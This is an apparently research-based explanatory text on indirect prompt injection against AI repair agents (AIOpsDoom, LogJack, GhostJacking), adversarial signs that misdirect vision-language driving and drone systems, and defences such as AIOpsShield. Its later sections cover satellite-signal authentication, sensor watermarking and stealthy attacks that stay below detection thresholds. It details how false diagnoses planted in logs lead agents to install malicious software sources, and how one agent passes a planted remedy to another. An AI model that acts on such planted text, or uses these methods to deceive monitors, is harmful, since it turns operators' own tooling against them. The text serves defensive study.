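Pasquini and colleagues wrote a program called AIOpsDoom that automates a false-diagnosis attack. It first collects public information about a website, such as its server software, and lists the pages and forms that accept input. It then sends requests designed to fail and puts a false diagnosis, written for that site, in the fields that visitors can fill in. The attacker doesn't need to know which fields the site logs, because the program tries as many as it can find.

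In one example, the program asked a social network to follow a user whose name was the text of the diagnosis. No such user existed, so the server recorded the name in its error log, and the many failed requests set off the alert that started the repair agent. After checking several performance metrics, the agent read the web server's log and found the diagnosis, which was that the errors occurred because the server software didn't support an encryption standard. The agent then recommended the attacker's remedy, an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled.

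The agent also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its report. This detail makes the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who reviews it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three demonstration websites with two agent frameworks, ReAct and Flash, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent apply one of three remedies: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

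| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Website | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent framework | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Remedy | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, security setting 88% |

The 82% for the hotel site corresponds to 11 failures in 60 trials, but the paper's breakdown lists 13 failures, which would make the rate 78%.

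The hotel site was the hardest to attack because outsiders' text reached its telemetry only through the web addresses recorded in traces. Codes replace spaces and many punctuation marks in web addresses, so the planted diagnosis was badly garbled when it reached the agent. The number of planted records mattered less. The attack produced about 22 records per 100 requests on the hotel site and 5.5 on the shop, but it succeeded more often on the shop.

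A trial counted as a success if the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. A separate language model judged this, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They did not break into the websites as part of the trials. Where an engineer carries out the repairs, the engineer could still refuse the remedy.

The websites also had no faults, so the attacker's failed requests were the main symptom the agent had to explain. A real fault would have given the agent a competing explanation, but that might not have helped. *SREGym* (2026), a test of repair agents with no attacker, found that unrelated disturbances made every combination of agent and model worse at diagnosis. In several cases, the agents found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

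The attack doesn't depend on an alert either. When Pasquini and colleagues had the Flash agent, running on GPT-4.1, do a routine inspection without telling it about any incident, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

### Why a diagnosis can succeed where a command fails

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, role-playing requests and claims to be a developer. Each ended with the harmful remedy. They tested these only on the easiest target, the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, and ran each three times.

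All ten failed every time. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of trials and ignored it in 42.9%. In the other 3.6%, it ran out of steps. (These percentages fit 28 trials, not the expected 30.)

This is probably because an order to abandon the task conflicts with the agent's goal, and developers train models to refuse well-known orders of this kind. By contrast, the agent is looking for a diagnosis with a remedy. Pasquini and colleagues call their method "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy the stated goal but not its intent.

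The diagnosis also fits the evidence because the attacker caused the errors it is meant to explain, so an agent that checks for the errors will find them. A better clue is the repair advice itself, which doesn't belong in a username. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 was harder to fool because it was more likely to notice such oddities.

Their comparison does not show that commands always fail. Most of the ten standard injections read like messages to a chatbot, and none imitated a log or a system message. But Dorzhiev's simulated robot almost always followed orders formatted as system messages.

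Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar difference in security logs. They added text to 120 records of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to label each one. Orders to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack as harmless, but fake notes that appeared to come from someone in authority did 68% of the time.

When the model had to write summaries instead, the most effective text imitated the end of the log and added a verdict that the activity was harmless. The summary then omitted the attack, played it down or called it harmless in 96% of cases. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut the success rate of the false notes from 68% to 15%, but that of the imitated ending only from 96% to 75%. Text seems to be most effective when it looks like a normal part of the input.

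This also makes false diagnoses hard to filter out. Pasquini and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on them. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 caught none, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%.

### Tests on newer models

The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in these trials date from August 2024 and April 2025. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that repair cloud systems. Shah wrote 32 harmful log entries and similar records, ranging from blatant orders to false repair advice that cited nonexistent company procedures. Each model received each entry five times, and the test software intercepted the models' commands before they could do harm.

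| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% |

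GPT-4o's rate is much lower than the 96% that Pasquini and colleagues found, but Shah's test was harder for the attacker. It included blatant orders, and the first column counts only commands that exactly matched the planted one. GPT-4o again responded differently to orders and advice. It resisted one blatant order in all five trials and followed one piece of false repair advice in all five.

Detecting an attack did not always stop a model from doing something dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then ran the rest. Shah also says the planted text led the Claude models to come up with dangerous commands of their own. This is plausible for Sonnet 4.6, which ran no dangerous commands when the logs were harmless, but doubtful for Opus 4.6, which ran them in 18% of trials with harmless logs, slightly more often than in the attack trials.

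Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything cut the rate at which they ran planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30% of trials.

Sonnet 4.6 can still be misled, despite its score of zero. In August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack called GhostJacking, in which an attacker sends a website a malicious request containing a false security finding. The site's firewall blocks the request but logs its text. When someone asks an agent to review the log, the agent tries to fix the false problem by redirecting the site's traffic to the attacker. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, this worked 90% of the time against Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

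That figure comes from Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports nine successes in ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

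Repeated, adapted attempts may explain much of the gap between 0% and 90%. Shah used a fixed set of entries. Tenet says it also had one AI agent devise an attack on another, changing the wording after each refusal until the target complied. A model that resists 32 fixed texts may still comply with another, and an attacker who only has to send web requests can try many.

Tenet also showed how a false diagnosis can pass from one agent to another. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, has an agent called Seer. Seer read a planted error report and passed the false remedy to a coding agent as its own finding. The coding agent trusted Seer and ran the attacker's program. Warning the coding agent about text from outsiders might not have helped, because the advice came from an agent it trusted.

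Evidence from other products is more mixed. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let planted instructions extract company data through the AI assistant in Grafana, a monitoring product, without any action by a user. Varadarajan's *The Ghost in Your AI Stack* (2026) reports that Grafana Labs disputed this, saying that a user had to tell the assistant to act on the planted text even after warnings. Eye Security found that the agent OpenClaw stored outsiders' text in logs it might later read, but OpenClaw detected the planted instruction when Eye Security tested it.

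### Removing the text that outsiders can write

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from the telemetry without judging whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and request program on the website, with a harmless marker word in place of the diagnosis. The defender then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find places where outsiders can write text.

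A language model writes a pattern for each kind of record that contains the marker, to separate the outsider's text from the rest. Software tests each pattern, and if one fails, the model writes another. This produced 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel site.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with these patterns before the agent receives it. It replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12" and passes on everything else. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one username appears in fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original records.

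This is possible because most telemetry has a fixed structure and repair agents rarely need visitors' exact words. A chatbot that answers questions about a web page could not discard the page's text this way.

When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. But AIOpsShield had found the writable fields with the same program that the attacks used to fill them, so the test could not reveal fields that the program misses. Records without a regular structure could also get past AIOpsShield's patterns. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code, but this helps only if they use it to look for missed fields and do so again whenever the website changes. AIOpsShield also can't stop attackers who reach the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

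To test whether the agent needed the text that AIOpsShield removes, Pasquini and colleagues gave it 12 tasks without an attacker, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times without. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. This is limited evidence that the agent didn't need the text, because it failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, and removing text could not have lowered its score on those. The tasks also involved faults such as a wrongly configured network port, which have little to do with what visitors type. The agent might need the removed text if, for example, an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the shop's checkout.

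AIOpsShield also does not change numeric telemetry. An attacker can still raise the error count by sending thousands of failed requests, which might lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis without any planted text.

### Signs that redirect robots and vehicles

A robot with a camera and a vision-language model can also receive text from strangers, because the model can read signs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who put a sign in the camera's view without touching the vehicle or its software.

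A simple order on a sign often fails. In one example, a driving system based on GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign telling it to go ahead, but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. CHAI automates the search for signs that work. One language model suggests short phrases, and an optimizer tries them in different colours on several images of a scene. The attacker needs repeated access to the target model, and the researchers assume the attacker also knows the system prompt.

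The researchers tested the signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a car had to choose a manoeuvre, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
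|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the attack success rates overstate the signs' effect on it.

The driving signs gave instructions, but others gave false descriptions. The sign for the car search labelled an ordinary car as a police car, and a landing sign described a dangerous roof as safe. In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the other roof had the false sign, the drone landed among debris in 92% of runs.

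The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimized colours but poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, signs with good wording in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time, and signs with both optimized succeeded 73% of the time. Unlike an adversarial patch, such a sign works through the meaning of its words, so people can understand it too and might remove it. However, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also fooled the driving system.

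Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robot car with another vehicle directly in its way. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The rates for InternVL2.5, in the same order, were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The researchers define a successful attack as one that makes the car drive into the obstacle, but they describe evaluating photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so the figures probably count commands rather than collisions.

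GPT-4o's explanations show that it had recognized the danger. In one case it mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Some of the software agents that Yang and colleagues tested also used a false result after they had detected that it conflicted with other information.

A limited search found no repeat of these sign tests on models released in 2026. Shah's results show how much models can differ when they read planted text, so the success rates for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 may not apply to newer models.

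Simple defences would remove abilities that a vehicle needs. Ignoring all text in the camera image would stop the attack, but the vehicle could no longer read a sign held up by a road worker. Accepting instructions only from known people might work for a household robot, but not on a public street. Replacing outsiders' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does, would be difficult because an image has no fixed fields that show who wrote what.

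Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its physical situation.

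## Can a reading be proved genuine?

An autopilot that acts on the message "two metres east of the drop point" assumes three things: the message came from the drone's own satellite receiver, it is fresh, and the drone really is two metres east. Cryptography can support the first two, but it can't show that the position is true, because a receiver locked on to a forged signal will sign a false position just as it would a correct one.

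Machines usually authenticate messages to each other with a tag, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, so it can recompute the tag and check that the two match. Changing one digit of the message almost always changes the tag, and someone without the key can only guess the new one. If the sender adds a counter or the time to the message before computing the tag, the receiver can also reject a recording of an old message.

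### How Galileo authenticates its data

A shared key doesn't work for a satellite, because every receiver would hold the key and anyone with a receiver could forge messages. Digital signatures avoid this because only the sender has the private key needed to sign, while anyone can check the signature with a public key. But signatures are long. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, Galileo sends authentication data in previously reserved fields of its message. These fields hold 40 bits every two seconds, so a typical 512-bit signature would fill them for about 26 seconds.

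OSNMA therefore uses short tags and releases each key late. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) and Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, describe the steps:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a 40-bit tag, computed with a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
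3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver checks that the key is one of Galileo's.
5. The receiver computes the tag from the stored data and compares it with the stored tag.

Someone who guesses a 40-bit tag has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

The fourth step relies on a chain of keys. Galileo creates the last key first and derives each earlier key with a one-way function h, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form,

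earlier key = h(later key)

Galileo then releases the keys in the opposite order, earliest first. The receiver applies h to each new key and checks that the result is the key before it. A forger who knows all the released keys still can't calculate the next one. Only the first key in the chain needs a full digital signature.

Once a key is public, anyone can compute valid tags for false data, so the receiver must confirm that the data arrived before the key's release. This requires a clock set by some other means. The guidelines allow an uncertainty of less than 15 seconds either way. A receiver with a less accurate clock can use special tags whose keys arrive five minutes later than usual, but one that can't meet that looser limit must not use OSNMA. The guidelines also warn that the time a receiver computes from authenticated data is not itself authenticated, so resetting the clock from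 it carries a risk.

### Why genuine signals can still give a false position

OSNMA authenticates the satellites' orbits, their clock corrections and some related data. It does not authenticate a signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. According to the European Union guidelines, the resulting position therefore "cannot be considered authenticated".

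An attacker can exploit this by rebroadcasting genuine signals. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, a 2025 paper, points out that the checks still pass as long as the data, tag and key are authentic, match each other and meet the time requirement. Delaying one satellite's signal by 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance. OSNMA's time requirement is 30 seconds, which is 300 million times as long, so it can't detect the delay.

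OSNMA still makes spoofing harder because an attacker can no longer generate a whole false signal in advance from the public format. The attacker has to obtain the tags from the live signal, since nobody outside Galileo can predict them. This makes the smooth carry-off especially difficult, because the false signal must first line up with the real one. The attacker has to either guess the start of each unpredictable bit or send it late, and a receiver can look for the resulting errors.

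The guidelines recommend further checks, such as searching for a second copy of the signal, watching for unusual power, comparing the position with inertial sensors, and using several antennas to find the direction of each signal. Fernandez-Hernandez, who works on OSNMA at the European Commission, says that a receiver with such checks is "very complicated" to spoof. This is a weaker claim than saying the receiver is secure, and it depends on manufacturers adding the checks.

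### How many receivers use it

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a smart tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times, so the driver may have a motive to falsify the vehicle's position.

Catalano (2026), in *OSNMA success stories and new support tools*, counts more than 20 receiver models that implement OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre publishes a list of such receivers based on manufacturers' information, but does not test them. Catalano puts the current tachograph market at about 2 million units and the market for timing receivers in critical infrastructure at fewer than 20,000. Galileo has more than 4.5 billion users.

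For drones, Catalano cites forecasts that OSNMA could reach 70% of satellite receivers in the EU, limited mainly by its energy use. Other obstacles are that it takes longer to get the first authenticated position and that it covers only Galileo, so a receiver that combines Galileo with GPS can verify the Galileo data and still accept false GPS data. There are plans for Galileo to broadcast authentication for GPS data too, but not until after 2027.

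### Authenticating the distance as well as the data

The American counterpart, Chimera, also protects the distance measurement. A navigation satellite transmits a long, repeating pattern, and the receiver finds its distance by timing when the pattern arrives. Chimera uses a secret key to alter small parts of this pattern (Cole and Shah, 2026, *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*). The receiver records the signal, obtains the key afterwards and checks whether the alterations are in the right places. An attacker who generates the pattern from public information doesn't know where to put the alterations.

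The keys can arrive in the satellite's own message after some minutes, or over the internet within seconds. In the experimental version, each internet key covers 1.5 or 6 seconds of signal. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 120 metres in 6 seconds, so while it waits for a key it has to act on unverified positions or estimate its movement another way. *GPS Spoofing Resilience via NMA/Watermarks Authentication and IMU Prediction* (Esswein and Psiaki, 2026) studies an estimator that accepts only authenticated GPS measurements and uses inertial sensors to estimate movement during the delay.

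Chimera is not yet part of GPS. It is one of the experiments on NTS-3, a test satellite. SatNews' *U.S. Space Force's L3Harris-built NTS-3 satellite successfully launches* (2025) reported the satellite's launch in August 2025. Cole and Shah say an adaptation of Chimera has been proposed for a future GPS service. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026) sets out the US Department of Transportation's plan. The newer civil signals would carry authentication for both data and distance, while a separate channel would authenticate only the data of the existing signals. The plan gives no date. In April 2026, the US Space Force (2026) listed the old L1 C/A signal as the fully operational civil signal, and its distance measurements would remain unprotected under this plan.

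Galileo is preparing a similar protection, the Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts the pattern of one of its signals. A receiver downloads encrypted pieces of the pattern that only future OSNMA keys can unlock, and records the signal. Once the key arrives, the receiver unlocks the pieces and compares them with the recording. The European GNSS Service Centre reports in *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* that internal tests on some satellites began in December 2025. An initial service should follow after 2027.

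The US Air Force Research Laboratory, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, calls Chimera "an extremely robust protection against GPS spoofing for civil users". This is reasonable for signals an attacker generates, but a rebroadcast of real signals also contains the secret alterations. Suppose an attacker receives all the satellite signals with one antenna 3 kilometres from the victim and retransmits them. The victim's receiver then computes the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own, and the 3-kilometre trip delays every signal by at least 10 microseconds.

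A good clock would reveal this delay. But an ordinary quartz clock can drift by about a microsecond per second, so after ten seconds of jamming the receiver could no longer distinguish the delay from its own clock error.

### Signed messages inside a robot

SROS2, the set of security tools for ROS 2, gives each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the channels it may read or write. Programs check each other's certificates before they exchange data, then attach a tag to each message. They can also encrypt the messages.

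This would have stopped the forged scans in Dorzhiev's experiment if the program that published them had no permission to use the LiDAR's channel. Dorzhiev calls it a "straightforward mitigation" but didn't test it. It would not help if the attacker took over the LiDAR's driver, the program that converts the sensor's output into ROS 2 messages, because the driver is allowed to publish scans. SROS2 also protects a scan only from the driver onward, so if someone alters the data on the cable between the sensor and the driver, the robot's own software can sign the false scan.

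Tags enlarge short messages proportionally more than long ones. A 16-byte tag adds about 1% to a scan with 360 distances at four bytes each (1,440 bytes), but a third to a 48-byte velocity command. SROS2 also adds some other data. Computing tags also takes processor time, which matters more for a stream of camera images than for an occasional command.

Managing the certificates may be the greater burden. Developers have to update the permissions when they add a channel, and a mistake or an expired certificate can stop a legitimate component from working. ROS 2 leaves these protections off by default. Dorzhiev says most deployments run without them, but gives no figures.

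Even a perfectly installed signing system would not stop an attacker from fooling the LiDAR with a laser. The sensor registers a false echo, the driver signs the scan, and every later check correctly confirms that the scan came from the LiDAR and that nobody altered it. To detect this attack, a system has to test the physical path between the world and the sensor.

### A secret nudge to the controls

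A defender can expose a replay attack by adding a small, secret random signal to the controls. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this method, called physical watermarking, in 2009.

Suppose the drifting buoy from earlier now has a motor. Each second, its controller corrects half of the estimated deviation from a target position and adds a random nudge d, in metres. The filter's gain is again 0.2, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the filter's prediction includes d. In normal operation the nudge shifts both the buoy and the reading by d, so the residual is unaffected.

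A recording contains the effect of an old nudge, d′, instead. During a replay,

residual = recorded residual + e

new e = 0.4 × old e + (d′ − d)

where e is the gap between the filter's prediction when the attacker made the recording and its prediction now. Without nudges, the last term is zero and the gap soon disappears. With them, every second adds a new mismatch.

The defender can look for this by multiplying each residual by the nudge before it and averaging the results. The average stays near zero in normal operation but settles near −σ² during a replay, where σ is the standard deviation of the nudges. It typically takes 9/σ² seconds for that difference to reach three standard deviations:

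| Size of nudges (σ) | Typical distance from target | Time to expose a replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 m | Never |
| 0.2 m | 0.52 m | 225 seconds |
| 0.5 m | 0.74 m | 36 seconds |

Larger nudges expose false data sooner (last column) but make the buoy's position vary more (middle column). The nudges add 1.33σ² to the variance of the position, and halving the detection time doubles this added variance. Mo and Sinopoli found the same proportionality for linear systems in general, using a standard measure of control performance that also counts the effort of the motors. A water tank can probably tolerate more extra movement than a drone flying between buildings.

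The watermark misses false signals that an attacker adds to live readings. It can also fail against an attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant, because that attacker can calculate the expected response and add it to the false readings. The check must also run on a computer that the attacker doesn't control. Stuxnet had taken over the plant's controllers, so a watermark that those controllers generated and checked would have been little use.

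### Random pulses and tones

A LiDAR or radar can run a similar test without moving the vehicle, because it transmits its own signal and can make it unpredictable. If a LiDAR varies its firing time randomly within one microsecond, the false points from an attacker who sends pulses at a fixed time scatter over 150 metres. In tests by Sato and colleagues, random timing made attacks that add false objects less successful on average but did much less against attacks that remove real ones.

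An attacker can also get around the randomness by capturing each pulse as it arrives and sending back a copy, which has the right timing and fingerprint. But the copy can't arrive earlier than a real reflection from the attacker's position. An attacker 20 metres ahead who waits 100 nanoseconds before replying creates a point at 35 metres, and no reply to that pulse can create one closer than 20 metres. If the pulses were fired at regular intervals, the attacker could wait and send the reply just after the next pulse, so that it looked like a close object. Random timing prevents this, so it limits where a false object can appear even when it doesn't rule one out.

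A car radar can vary how fast its tone rises. If an attacker imitates the wrong rate, the frequency difference the radar uses to calculate distance keeps changing, so the false echo spreads across many distances instead of forming one clear object. The spread signal can still hide weak genuine echoes, so part of the spoofing problem becomes a jamming problem. As with LiDAR, a device that captures and returns the radar's own tone doesn't have to predict it, and neither does a reflective tag.

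A radar can also switch off its transmitter at random moments and check that the echoes stop. It must first wait one microsecond for genuine echoes from objects up to 150 metres away to arrive. If an attacker is 30 metres away, the signal's journey there and back takes 0.2 microseconds, which leaves the attacker 0.8 microseconds to notice the silence and stop transmitting. The radar would detect an attacker whose equipment took longer. These limits follow from the speed of light, and a real radar's performance would also depend on its electronics.

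### Labels for a language model's inputs

Software can attach a provenance label to each item in a language model's prompt, giving its source, its age and whether its tag was valid. For Dorzhiev's robot, this would restore information missing from the words "front: close". Ordinary code can use these labels to discard stale or unsigned readings before they reach the model.

Labels are less dependable when the model has to interpret them. The models Yang and colleagues tested largely ignored reliability scores on search results, and marking log fields as untrusted only partly protected the model Pandey and Bhujang tested. If the labels are part of the prompt's text, an outsider can also fake them. The software therefore has to keep the real labels separate from the text they describe and enforce the important rules itself.

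A "verified" label can also cover too much. When the parcel shop's server logs a failed request, the log line comes from the server and is recent and unaltered, but the username in it may contain a false diagnosis written by a stranger. A single label on the whole line would make that diagnosis appear to come from the server, so each field needs its own label. Similarly, a signature on a camera image can verify that the image is genuine, but not that a sign shown in it is accurate.

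Labels are easily lost when one model summarizes text for another, as happened when Sentry's agent passed on a planted remedy as its own finding. A cautious rule would give every summary the label of its least trusted source. That rule would have marked the remedy as coming from an outsider, but it would also put the same label on almost everything a repair agent reads, because most of the summaries it receives draw on at least one record that visitors can write to.

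## How can a system act safely when its readings may be false?

A valid signature doesn't prove that a reading is true, so a system often has to act on readings that might be false. It can monitor the residuals for signs of an attack, but it must decide how much evidence justifies interrupting its work. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time before the system responds.

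### False alarms and delay

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for small, persistent errors by keeping a running total of the residuals:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − reference value)

The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold, and the sum then resets to zero. Subtracting the reference value at every step stops ordinary noise from building up. Engineers usually set the reference value to half the shift they want to detect.

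For the drifting buoy, whose false position moved 0.05 metres each second, the residuals averaged 0.25 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The reference value is therefore 0.125. Without an attack, the sum tends to fall by 0.125 a step and keeps returning to zero. During the attack, it rises by 0.125 a step on average.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of steps before an alarm:

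steps = (e^(−2mL) + 2mL − 1) / (2m²)

Here m is the average change per step, +0.125 during the attack and −0.125 otherwise. L is the threshold plus 1.166, which corrects for the sum overshooting the threshold. With a threshold of 10, 2mL is 2.79 during the attack, and the formula gives (0.06 + 2.79 − 1) / 0.03125, or about 59 steps. The buoy's filter runs once a second:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the attack | False shift by then |
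|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 s (7 minutes) | 59 s | 3.0 m |
| 20 | 6,150 s (1 hour 43 minutes) | 137 s | 6.9 m |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms 15 times rarer but detection only 2.3 times slower. Both detection times are slightly too short because the average residual takes several seconds to reach 0.25. The test also detects drift in only one direction, and adding a second sum for the other direction would double the number of false alarms. Even so, the test works much better than the alarm that checked each residual separately, which barely reacted while the false position moved 30 metres.

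*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) argues that the choice of detection threshold is especially important in physical systems, because the threshold affects how much damage an undetected attack can do. An error of 7 metres may not matter to a buoy in open water, but it could make a drone hit a building.

Systems with several sensors often add up squared residuals, as *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes. The sum combines all the sensors into one number, but squaring discards the direction of each error. For the buoy, the attack raises the average squared residual only from 1 to 1.06, so this version would take much longer to detect the drift.

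### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker can respond by moving the false position more slowly. With the threshold at 20, the same formula gives:

| Drift | Average time to the first alarm | False shift by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 137 s | 6.9 m |
| 0.025 m/s | 448 s | 11.2 m |
| 0.01 m/s | 1,755 s | 17.6 m |
| 0.001 m/s | 5,370 s | 5.4 m |

At any constant rate, the drift reaches at most about 18 metres on average before the first alarm. The test limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and individual attacks can go well beyond the average. The limit also depends on someone investigating every alarm and correcting the position. At a drift of 0.001 metres per second, alarms come only slightly more often than they do without an attack, so an operator could easily dismiss one as false.

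An attacker who knows the filter and can control each residual can avoid the alarm by raising the sum to its threshold and holding it there, as *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes. For the buoy, raising the sum to 20 moves the estimate by 0.2 × 20 = 4 metres. Residuals of 0.125 then keep the sum constant while the estimate moves another 0.025 metres every second. After an hour, the estimate is about 94 metres off.

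A long period without alarms might be a sign of an attack. If false alarms occur every 1 hour 43 minutes on average, five hours without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. But *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also describes "hidden" attacks, which trigger alarms at the normal rate. An attacker can also switch the attack on and off, so that the sum falls during the pauses. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) finds this especially effective against systems that allow few false alarms.

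A position reference that the attacker can't reach is a better remedy than a more sensitive test. In the simulations of *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a drift of 1 centimetre per second produced an error of 3.6 metres within 400 seconds. When some of the drones had an independent position reference, the error of those drones stayed at about 0.45 metres. Drones without one measured their distances to the others and kept their error to 0.56 metres.

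### Continuing without the suspect sensor

If the satellite position is suspect, a drone can ignore it and navigate by its inertial sensors. Their errors grow quickly, however, because the software has to add up acceleration twice to get a position. A constant acceleration error a causes a position error of

½ × a × t²

after t seconds. Suppose a is 0.02 metres per second squared, which a tilt error of just over a tenth of a degree would cause. The position is then off by 1 metre after 10 seconds, 36 metres after a minute and 900 metres after five minutes. Better sensors drift more slowly, and a camera or wheel sensor can provide some correction, but inertial navigation alone gives a small drone only a short time to reach safety.

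Ignoring the false sensor also leaves the error it has already caused. When the buoy's alarm triggers at a threshold of 20, the estimate is wrong by almost 7 metres. The software could return to a stored estimate from before the attack and use inertial data to reconstruct the movement since then, but over 137 seconds the same acceleration error would add up to about 190 metres. This method would reduce the error only if the attack had begun less than 5 seconds earlier.

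A system should also keep using the sensors that still work. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested a recovery method that disconnects every sensor after an alarm. They attacked two of a drone's five sensors, the satellite receiver and the accelerometer. During take-off, the drone rose to 18 metres instead of 10, because the recovery software had no reading to show that the drone had reached the right height. During a second attack, it landed 15 metres from its target.

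Their alternative, DeLorean, identifies which sensors are under attack and ignores only those. When choosing which stored states to trust, it also allows for the time an attack may have gone unnoticed. It recovered from 93% of attacks in tests on four real and two simulated vehicles. The tests assumed that the vehicle's path was clear of obstacles and that every journey began without an attack.

A later study suggests these assumptions matter a great deal. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) tested DeLorean on simulated missions with obstacles and rules such as a geofence and a minimum altitude. DeLorean recovered in only about 46% of cases, and most of its failures ended in collisions. The other four methods in the comparison did no better.

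SpecGuard uses a separate controller, trained by trial and error in simulation to follow the mission's rules while the vehicle recovers from an attack. SpecGuard succeeded in 92% of simulated missions with obvious attacks and 90% with stealthy ones. When the researchers kept SpecGuard's corrected state estimate but used the vehicle's ordinary controller, the success rate fell to 46%, which they attribute to the ordinary controller's tendency to overcompensate during an attack.

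The researchers also flew 20 short missions with a real drone and drove 20 with a real rover. With SpecGuard, the drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of its missions, and neither crashed. Without SpecGuard, a false gyroscope signal made the rover hit an obstacle five seconds after the attack began. SpecGuard used about 15% more processor time on the drone. Twenty missions are too few to give a precise success rate, and most of the evaluation involved attacks on one sensor at a time. When the researchers attacked the satellite receiver and gyroscope together in simulation, SpecGuard broke a mission rule in 24% of cases, almost twice as often as with one sensor.

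### When stopping helps the attacker

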